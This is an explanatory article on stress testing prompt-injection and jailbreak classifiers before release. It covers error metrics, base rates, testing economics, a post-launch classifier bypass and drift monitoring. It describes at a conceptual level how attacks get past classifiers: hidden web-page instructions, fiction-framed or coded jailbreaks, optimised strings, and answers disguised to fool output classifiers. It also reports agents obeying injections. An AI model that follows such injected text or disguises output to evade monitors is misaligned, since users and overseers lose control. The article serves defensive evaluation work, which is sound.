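# Stress testing prompt-injection and jailbreak classifiers before release

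## What do these classifiers do, and how do they fail?

A security classifier is a model that scores text passing into or out of an AI system and labels it as an attack or as harmless. Companies use them as an extra defence because training does not reliably stop a language model from following hostile instructions or giving help that its maker has forbidden. Classifiers also make mistakes. Stress testing means running a classifier under conditions deliberately harder than everyday use to find those mistakes, preferably before the product is released.

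### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

People often confuse the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking", which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) was already complaining about two years ago. The easiest way to tell the two attacks apart is to ask who is attacking whom.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in content that an AI will process, hoping the AI will follow it against the user's wishes. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page of soup recipes, and the page's author has hidden a line telling any AI that reads it to praise the author's brand of saucepan. The user never sees the line and gets an advertisement instead of a summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the trick to phishing, with the AI as the one deceived. An injection is called "indirect" when it arrives through a document, web page or tool result.

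In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards. Suppose a company has trained a model never to explain how stage magicians do their tricks. A user who wants to learn a trick asks for a play in which a retired magician teaches it to an apprentice, hoping the model will treat the request as fiction.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is less clear than the two examples suggest. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. This includes "direct" injection, where users type something that overrides the application designer's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, counts an attack as injection only if there is a trusted instruction to override. By this definition, a customer who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor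 has carried out a prompt injection, because the customer overrode only the shop's rules. For testing, the practical difference between the two is that the hostile text appears in different places and among different kinds of harmless text.

### Where a classifier sits

The simplest place to put a classifier is in front of the model, where it reads what the user types. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for this position that lets the application decide how to respond to a flag. The application may block the prompt, send it to a larger model, ask for clarification, log it or call in a person.

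A classifier at this point can catch a jailbreak but not the injection in the soup page, because the user's request is innocent and the hostile line enters only when the AI fetches the page. Catching it takes a classifier that checks retrieved content and tool results as they arrive. *AgentRedBench* (2026) builds one and points out that well-known guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, were trained on chat-style text rather than tool output.

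A third option is to check the model's answer before the user gets it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that attackers could get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. The team switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation and keeps checking as the model writes. Their version used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced.

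### How developers build them

Most downloadable detectors are fine-tuned text classifiers. A developer trains a small pretrained language model further on labelled examples so that it gives each text an attack score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared several of these detectors, including some built on DeBERTa-v3, a compact Microsoft model, and newer ones built on ModernBERT and Qwen3. They process between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), so long documents have to be split into pieces.

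A probe works on a language model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains the appeal for a company like Google. The model produces its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost, while having a second model of similar ability watch every conversation could double the bill. The catch is access, since a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet cannot see its activations.

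The remaining kind is a judge, a general language model prompted with a question about the text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the judge is given the user's request and one tool result, and classifies whether the result contains an attempt to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), judges give each finished chunk of text a whole-number score from 0 to 100, whereas probes score every token as it arrives. Judges are slow. In *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), the judge took about a second, compared with about 6 milliseconds for a small fine-tuned classifier, but it was the most accurate detector in the comparison, at about 93%.

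That ranking does not hold everywhere. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both as a judge and as the source of activations for a probe. The judge caught 7.1% of indirect injections and flagged 4.4% of harmless texts, while the probe caught 66.7% and flagged 6.8%. The judge's performance depended heavily on its instructions. Across four wordings tested on a smaller sample, its catch rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts. A result for an LLM judge therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

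### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all of these classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the classifier flags an input. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The table shows how an invented classifier scored 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Each row gives the number of inputs in one band of scores, then the TPR and FPR if the threshold is at the bottom of that band.

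| Score band | Attacks in band | Harmless inputs in band | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 50 | 0.4 | 85% | 8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 120 | 0.2 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5 | 800 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier misses 60 attacks and raises 10 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 catches 30 more attacks but adds 20 false alarms, a trade many owners would accept. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 catches only 10 more attacks and adds 120 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier whose scores better separate attacks from harmless inputs.

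AUROC measures that separation with a single number, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The table's 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs form 100,000 pairs. A pair counts as a win if the attack is in a higher band than the harmless input, and as half a win if both are in the same band. Each of the 40 attacks in the top band gets 990 wins against harmless inputs in lower bands and 5 from the 10 in its own band, for a total of 40 × 995 = 39,800. The other bands contribute 29,400, 14,175, 8,600 and 2,000. The total is 93,975 wins out of 100,000, an AUROC of 0.94.

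That classifier sounds good but misses most attacks at an FPR of 1%. Real detectors can show a wider gap between AUROC and the TPR at a low FPR. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals against twelve attack families, each a group of attacks that work in the same way. One detector, guarding a Llama 2 model, had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family but flagged only 11.4% of its attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Those attacks scored above nearly all harmless prompts, but most scored just below the threshold. Loosening the threshold slightly raised the measured FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. AUROC can't show such a jump because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

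A detector's default threshold is not a safe guide either. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default settings, and no method in the comparison caught more than 12.5% at an FPR of 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows the opposite failure, which TPR alone would hide. A published classifier from the company deepset caught every attack in the test but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts, an FPR of 79%.

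### What the errors cost

The harm from a missed attack depends on what the attacker was after. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists leaked data and unauthorised actions as harms from indirect injections. The harm from a jailbreak comes from the dangerous help the model gives, and its size depends on how much that help adds to what the person could get elsewhere.

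A classifier failure can also have consequences out of proportion to the harm it causes. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers found a way around them, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, though this is the company's account of its own product. The company suspended access for all users until July 1. Its retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

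False alarms block legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model, along with everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as less harmful than the alternative, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. In the table's terms, it set a low threshold because it worried more about misses than about complaints.

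The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. If the flag just sends the text to a slower second check, the user may notice only a delay, but if it ends the conversation, the user can't use the product for that task.

### What makes a test a stress test

Production traffic, the requests and content a released system handles in daily use, contains few attacks and a lot of harmless text that is easy to classify. A stress test deliberately differs from it. Testers can add more attacks, use stronger or unfamiliar ones, include more ambiguous harmless text, or make operating conditions harsher. Changing these separately makes it easier to find the cause of a bad result.

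Adding attacks to a test set gives a steadier estimate of the TPR. Attacks made up 66% of the test prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* and 88.2% in *From Detection to Decision*. Changing the proportion of attacks does not in itself change the TPR or the FPR, because the TPR is calculated only from attacks and the FPR only from benign prompts, but it does distort overall accuracy. On the first test set, a program that labels every prompt an attack is right 66% of the time, and the deepset classifier scored 73% despite its false alarms.

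An attack's strength depends on how hard the attacker tries. Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks without tailoring them to the detectors, so the detectors' low catch rates come from a fairly easy test. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves, are harder to stop. To get such attacks, a product's owners use red teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the product on their behalf. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on their final system.

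Attacks that were not designed to evade a classifier can also get past it if they come from a source it was not trained on. Fomin trained probes on all but one of a collection of datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912. Results for a single product can vary much more. ProtectAI's detector caught 78.9% of the indirect injections in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* and 8% of those in Fomin's collection. Fomin warns that doing well on unfamiliar data does not show that a classifier can withstand attacks designed to evade it, so the two need separate tests.

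Classifiers can also fail by flagging harmless text that resembles an attack. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) gave probes harmless text formatted like an injection, and standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of it. The same kind of probe can look excellent in the usual evaluation, where a text's length and position in the conversation are enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model.

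Operating conditions are features of the setting that can make a classifier perform worse even when the attacks stay the same, such as very long inputs, heavy load or a tight limit on delay. Length alone can cause failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones, which a released model receives whenever somebody pastes in a report or a codebase.

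## Why does ordinary traffic hide a classifier's failures?

A classifier can run on live traffic for weeks, produce reassuring figures and still miss a large share of attacks. Attacks are so rare that even a big sample of traffic may contain none. When the classifier misses one, usually nobody finds out. If the classifier is new, attackers have not yet tried to learn how to evade it.

### A day of traffic

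Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 1 in 20,000 is an attack. Its classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%. A typical day looks like this, with the false alarms rounded:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 998,950 | 999,950 |
| Total | 1,040 | 998,960 | 1,000,000 |

Only 40 of the 1,040 flags are correct, or about 4%. Statisticians call this share the precision. Unlike the TPR and the FPR, it depends on how common attacks are:

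precision = (a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

where a is the share of requests that are attacks. If half the requests were attacks, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

Accuracy is even less useful. The classifier labels 99.9% of the day's requests correctly, but a program that flags nothing scores 99.995%, because it mislabels only the 50 attacks.

If the owner checks a random sample of 10,000 requests by hand and finds no misses, they learn very little about the TPR. Such a sample contains half an attack on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. Only about one sample in ten includes an attack that the classifier missed.

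Real detectors show the same effect. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that check an AI agent's tool-call records for signs that an injection has taken over the agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. About half the records in the test pool were attacks, which gives a precision of about 80%. If 2% of records were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

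### How common are attacks in practice?

The figure of 1 in 20,000 is invented, but it is not obviously too low. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections. A partly manual check of the matches confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. The true number is higher, because a phrase search misses injections that are worded unusually. But many of the injections found come from site owners who want to confuse or turn away AI crawlers, and don't target the user. The pages are also on only 285 sites, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on where it browses.

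Google ran a similar search of the same archive and published the results in April 2026. Most of the initial matches were harmless, including research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The malicious category was small but grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the AI search company Perplexity, comes closer to what a classifier faces because it uses live traffic. Over about a year, a deployed browser agent's own classifier flagged roughly 603,000 of the pages the agent read. The team added a daily sample of pages containing suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three language models vote twice each on whether a page really contained an injection. Only 58,036 of about 1.09 million candidates, or 5.3%, got the required four votes. That 5.3% is not the classifier's precision,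 because the candidates included pages chosen for their phrases as well as flagged pages. But even if every confirmed injection came from a flagged page, only about 10% of the flagged pages would have contained one. The study does not give the total number of pages the agent read, so an attack rate can't be calculated from it.

All three counts cover injections. Jailbreak attempts happen in private conversations, where usually only the company running the product can count them.

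### Misses leave no label

An email user who finds spam in the inbox can mark it as junk, which tells the filter's owner about the miss. Owners of prompt-injection and jailbreak classifiers rarely get such reports. If a hidden instruction in a web page about soup makes a model add a saucepan advertisement to its summary, the user who asked for the summary doesn't know that the instruction caused it. A user who jailbreaks a model got what they wanted and has no reason to report it. People whose harmless requests the classifier blocks do complain, so the owner hears much more about false alarms than about misses and may loosen the classifier in response.

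Reviewing the flagged requests doesn't reveal the TPR. In the example, reviewers who read all 1,040 flagged requests would find 40 attacks, but they wouldn't know how many more were among the 998,960 requests that nobody read. The TPR would be 80% if there were 50 attacks in total, but only 10% if there were 400. The review does reveal the precision, and it gives a good estimate of the FPR because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the total number of requests is close to the number of harmless ones.

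A stratified sample works better because reviewers can read more of the traffic where misses are likely. The owner divides traffic into groups, reviews a known fraction of each, and weights each reviewed request by the number of requests it represents. Suppose reviewers read all 1,040 flagged requests, the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and a random 10,000 of the remaining 988,960, and that 8 of the day's 10 misses are in the high-scoring group. The reviewers find 40 caught attacks and those 8 misses. About 98% of the time, they find no misses in the random group and estimate the TPR at 40/48, or 83%, close to the true 80%.

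The estimate is fragile, though. If one of the two remaining misses turns up in the random group, it counts for about 99 requests, and the estimated TPR drops to 27%. Stratifying by score works well for near misses but poorly for attacks that the classifier rates as plainly harmless. A second detector that works differently can catch some of those attacks, as the suspicious phrases did for Chen and colleagues. But their pool excluded pages with neither a flag nor a suspicious phrase, so any injections on those pages remain uncounted.

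The other option is to enrich the sample with attacks whose labels the testers already know. With 1,000 known attacks, testers can find the TPR by counting how many the classifier catches. The formula above then converts the result to a precision at whatever attack rate the owner expects. This conversion assumes that the attacks and harmless text in the test resemble those in production. The type of harmless text can greatly affect precision. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 11.7% at a 2% attack rate if all the harmless records were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

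### Nobody has studied a new classifier yet

Outsiders can't test attacks against a classifier before its release, so in its first weeks much of the hostile text it receives was written for other systems or for no particular system. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Google saw few advanced attempts to steal data, even though security researchers had published working methods in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research at scale.

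A high catch rate on this material is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform once attackers adjust. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection unchanged against seven AI agents, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After an automated attacker revised the same injections in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. These figures measure how often agents obeyed the injections, not how often a classifier missed them, but they show how weak attacks sampled from live traffic can be.

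### Converting stress-test results to a traffic estimate

A stress test usually contains far more of some attack families than production does. To estimate the TPR on current traffic, the owner multiplies each family's TPR by its share of real attacks and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for an invented jailbreak classifier and three attack families.

| How the attacker disguises the request | Share of attacks | TPR | Caught per 1,000 attacks | Missed per 1,000 attacks |
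|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fiction | 90% | 99% | 891 | 9 |
| In a rare language | 9% | 95% | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| In a code | 1% | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| All attacks | 100% | 97.85% | 978.5 | 21.5 |

An overall TPR of about 98% describes today's traffic well but is a poor guide to next month's, because attackers choose the mix of attacks. If they discover that coded requests get through and all switch to them, the TPR falls to 20% without any change to the classifier, and misses rise from about 22 to 800 per 1,000 attacks.

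The average also gives the developer little reason to fix the problem. Coded requests are 1% of attacks but account for 37% of the misses. Raising their TPR from 20% to 90% would add only 0.7 percentage points to the overall TPR.

Each family's share of attacks is hard to measure because the owner mostly sees attacks that the classifier caught. A family therefore looks rarer the worse the classifier does on it. Only 2 of the 978.5 caught attacks in the table are coded, so coded attacks appear to make up 0.2% of attacks when they really make up 1%.

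Gaps this wide occur in real detectors. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a detector guarding a Llama 3 model caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across twelve families, counting each family equally, but only 0.2% of attacks in one family, where the attacker adds an optimised string to the request. A weighted average is useful for estimating how many attacks get through today, but the owner also needs the TPR for each family, especially the lowest, to know which kinds of attack could get through most often if attackers switched to them.

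### Why a hard test does not forecast everyday failures

A failure rate from a stress test doesn't reliably predict the rate in production either. A classifier may miss 30% of the attacks in a test because the testers picked attacks that earlier classifiers had missed. Real attackers, most of whom put in less effort, might get past it much less often.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI warns that three sets of test results don't represent performance on ordinary traffic. It built one of the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Another test consists of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models. Those older models naturally do worse on it, and OpenAI says their scores don't represent their performance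 on real traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) illustrates how large the difference can be. On the hard set for harassment, GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden content in 82.2% of cases and so failed in 17.8%. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, the company estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially break the harassment policy. The second rate is about 300 times lower, but it is a share of all turns, most of which have nothing to do with harassment, while the first is a share of difficult cases only. Both rates describe the model's answers before any classifier acts, but a classifier's miss rate on hard attacks differs from its misses per million requests for the same reason.

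A test can also underestimate false alarms if its harmless text is easier to classify than what real users write. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's thresholds on curated instructions, aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. On prompts from real users, the FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which model the detector guarded.

An owner can measure production rates more directly by replaying ordinary traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that broke the rules. It then compared the predicted rates with those observed after release. Among 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the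 direction of the change in 12. Predictions from the hard prompts were right in 7, about as good as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the replay was sometimes far off on the size of a rate, underestimating one type of misbehaviour by a factor of 21.

For a security classifier, the equivalent is to run it over recorded traffic, which gives a realistic estimate of the FPR and of how many flags reviewers will have to handle. It won't give a reliable TPR, because attacks are as rare in the recording as in the traffic it came from. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it made up at least about 0.003% of traffic, and the ten missed attacks in the invented day come to 0.001%. They recommend keeping deliberately difficult tests for rare, serious failures. OpenAI made its tests harder in 2025 because its recent models scored almost perfectly on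 the standard set, so the results no longer showed whether a new model was any safer.

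## Why find failures before release instead of in production?

A developer who finds a way past a classifier before release can fix the flaw before outsiders can exploit it. After release, an attacker may find it first, and the developer has to repair the classifier while people are relying on the product. Early testing is therefore often worth paying for, but it can't find every failure and sometimes costs more than it saves.

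### The case for finding failures early

The argument has four premises, and each holds better for some products than for others.

An owner often learns about an attack the classifier missed in production only through the harm it causes, because missed attacks rarely produce a report. Outside researchers sometimes find and report weaknesses in released products, but an owner who relies on this risks attackers finding them first.

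A working bypass can also spread before the developer fixes it. Copying is easy and common, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a small set of templates. Fixing a bypass takes longer than copying one. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic took 18 days to announce its retrained classifier. However, a bypass that takes skilled prompting and many retries is much harder to spread than one that works on the first try.

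Some failures in production cause permanent harm. If an injection makes an assistant email a customer list to a stranger, retraining the classifier won't get the list back. Other failures, such as an unwanted advertisement in a summary, do little lasting damage. Finding failures before release therefore matters most for products that can access private data, send messages or spend money, and for models that could give seriously dangerous help.

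Finally, the developer has more options before release. It can redesign the system, move the threshold, remove a risky feature or delay the release. After release, it can still change the threshold in minutes, but in an emergency it has little time to measure how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would cause. Larger changes, such as replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, take longer.

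### A bypass found after launch

Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 shows that finding a flaw after release can have serious consequences, even when the flaw may be minor. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain.

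The government's order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted partners could use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

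The severity of the bypass is disputed, as CNAS notes. Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. CNAS reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access.

The case is weaker evidence for early testing than it appears. Testers had already spent thousands of hours, so more of the same testing might not have found the bypass. Even if it had, Anthropic might have released the model anyway, because it considers the behaviour a borderline case that its classifiers block only out of caution. Still, finding the bypass before launch would have let Anthropic judge the severity itself and fix the problem without interrupting anyone's work. Instead, it was found after launch, the government made its own judgement,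 and customers lost the model for 19 days.

### When does testing pay for itself?

A simple model compares the price of a test with the losses it is expected to prevent. Testing pays when

C < p × (L − E)

where C is the cost of the test, p is the chance that it finds a serious flaw, L is the expected cost of leaving that flaw in the released product, and E is the cost of fixing it before release.

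Here is an example with invented numbers. There is a 40% chance that a classifier has one serious flaw, and a test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, so the probability p that the test finds a flaw is 20%. Retraining the classifier costs $100,000 before or after release. If the flaw comes to light after release, harm and disruption add $2.9 million, so the total loss L is $3 million. The expected saving from the test is 20% of $2.9 million, or $580,000. A test that costs $200,000 is therefore a good investment, and it would break even if p were about 7%.

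Two changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. The chance that anyone would discover the flaw in production may be only 50%, which cuts L to $1.5 million. Or testing may delay the release by two weeks, and each week costs $100,000 in lost business.

| Scenario | Expected saving | Cost of testing | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $580,000 | $200,000 | $380,000 |
| 50% chance that nobody finds the flaw | $280,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
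| Two-week delay | $580,000 | $400,000 | $180,000 |
| Both | $280,000 | $400,000 | −$120,000 |

Each additional round of testing is expected to save less. Under the original assumptions, a first round that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 40% to 25%, and a second round is then expected to save $362,500. If that round also finds nothing, a third is worth about $207,000, barely more than it costs. A fourth would be worth about $112,000, so the developer should stop at three. This assumes that every round has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, regardless of what earlier rounds missed. But a team that repeats the same methods will probably miss the same things, so the money for a second round is better spent on different testers or different kinds of attack.

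Nobody knows p or L very well, so the model is most useful for working out how likely a flaw would have to be for the test to be worthwhile, and then asking whether that seems plausible. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If an assistant leaks a stranger's medical records, much of the harm falls on the stranger, so a company that counts only its own losses will test too little.

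### Do late fixes really cost more?

A common argument for testing software early is that late repairs take far more work. Boehm and Basili (2001) put this claim first in their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, quotes an earlier estimate by Boehm and a colleague of 50 to 200 times for mistakes in a system's requirements. But Boehm and Basili put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and said that good design can lower it considerably in large ones by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

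The evidence behind these ratios is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation for the claim led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related work. The textbook's curve used data from large systems of the 1970s, and the individual data points were never public. One later report listed nine sources, but only the textbook had real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples.

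Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. The table gives the median number of minutes per defect.

| Where the defect arose | Removed in early review | Removed in system testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
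| Code | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |

No difference between phases came close to a factor of 100, and nearly all were too small to tell apart from chance. The one exception was a threefold increase for defects introduced in planning and removed in unit testing.

The study doesn't show how much effort a fix takes after release, because its records end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, so a general law that late fixes take more effort should have shown up in their own data. That is a good argument against a universal law, though not evidence about fixes after delivery. The study also didn't account for how severe the defects were, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple documentation changes. All the teams followed the same disciplined development method, which may itself keep late repairs easy.

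The case for testing classifiers early doesn't depend on Boehm's ratio. In the invented example, retraining costs the same before and after release, so all the savings come from avoiding harm and disruption. Neither side of the software debate measured harm or disruption for classifiers. Boehm and Basili also report that about 0.3% of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime, which may be more relevant here than the ratio. If classifier flaws are similarly uneven, most of the benefit of early testing comes from finding a few very damaging ones, and testers should concentrate on the attacks that could do the most harm.

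### Objections to waiting for more tests

Testers can't foresee every attacker, as Fable 5 illustrates, and Anthropic suspects that no model can currently resist every jailbreak. A test can still be worthwhile without finding every flaw. The test in the invented example misses half the flaws and still saves far more than it costs. But a clean test isn't proof of safety, so the owner still needs ways to find failures after release.

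Delay can also make users less safe. Suppose an existing classifier catches 70% of attacks and its replacement catches 90%. If a product receives 50 attacks a day, then during two more weeks of testing the old classifier will miss about 140 attacks that the new one would have stopped. This objection to delay is strong when the new classifier protects a product people already use, but weaker when the classifier comes with a new and more capable model, because the delay also holds back the model's dangerous abilities.

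A middle course when replacing a classifier is to run both the old and new versions and block anything that either one flags. The combination catches at least as many attacks as the better of the two, so an unexpected weakness in the new version can't make protection worse than before. The drawback is more false alarms. If each classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same harmless requests.

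Testing also produces a collection of working attacks that would be valuable to a thief. Even after the developer fixes its own product, the same attacks may work on other companies' models. Automated testing makes the collection larger than a few human testers would write. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access to the attack texts and circulating only the results, such as the catch rate for each attack family. Leaving discovery to production is hardly safer, because an attacker may then be the first to find a working attack. But the risk of theft is a reason not to generate thousands of extra variants of an attack once the developer understands how it works.

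### What production can add

Some information is available only from a live product. The safest way to start collecting it is a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic but does not act on its decisions, so users notice nothing. The owner learns how many harmless requests the classifier would have blocked and whether it can keep up with the load. Like replaying recorded traffic, a shadow deployment gives little information about the true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks the classifier catches.

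The next step is a staged release, where the classifier first takes effect for a small share of users. If a product receives a million requests a day, 50 of them attacks, and turns on a new classifier for 1% of its traffic, the classifier will process about 10,000 harmless requests a day but only one attack every two days on average. That is enough harmless traffic to detect a surge in false alarms, but too few attacks to give more than a little information about how many the classifier misses. A staged release is therefore more useful for limiting the damage from a bad classifier. Attackers may also wait for the full release before using a bypass they have found.

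Choosing trusted users for the early stage has a similar effect. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations before Fable 5 returned to the public. Vetted organisations are unlikely to misuse a model, so their use is a good way to find which legitimate tasks the safeguards block. It reveals less about deliberate attacks unless the organisations are asked to try some.

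Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in people who think differently from the developer's own testers. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the security-reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic also published a list of the harms its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, which helps outsiders tell a real bypass from a permitted use.

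The company also needs to tell which reports are urgent. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many different harmful tasks they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. The June bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same work. Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

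### Monitoring for drift

A classifier can get worse after release even if nobody changes it, because the text it receives changes. Drift monitoring looks for such changes automatically, but it can't measure accuracy without labels for live requests. Instead, it checks whether the classifier's scores still look the way they did at the start.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the scores in the reference sample were below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest 100 scores are, the gap at that score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest gap across all score levels exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit using 50 streams of harmless prompts, so that only a few of them would trigger an alarm.

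Each main test fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The new prompts included paraphrased requests, text that mixed languages, and attacks with optimised strings added. A detection counted only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), which covered four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination. With a window of 100 scores, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts. Every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the matching stream.

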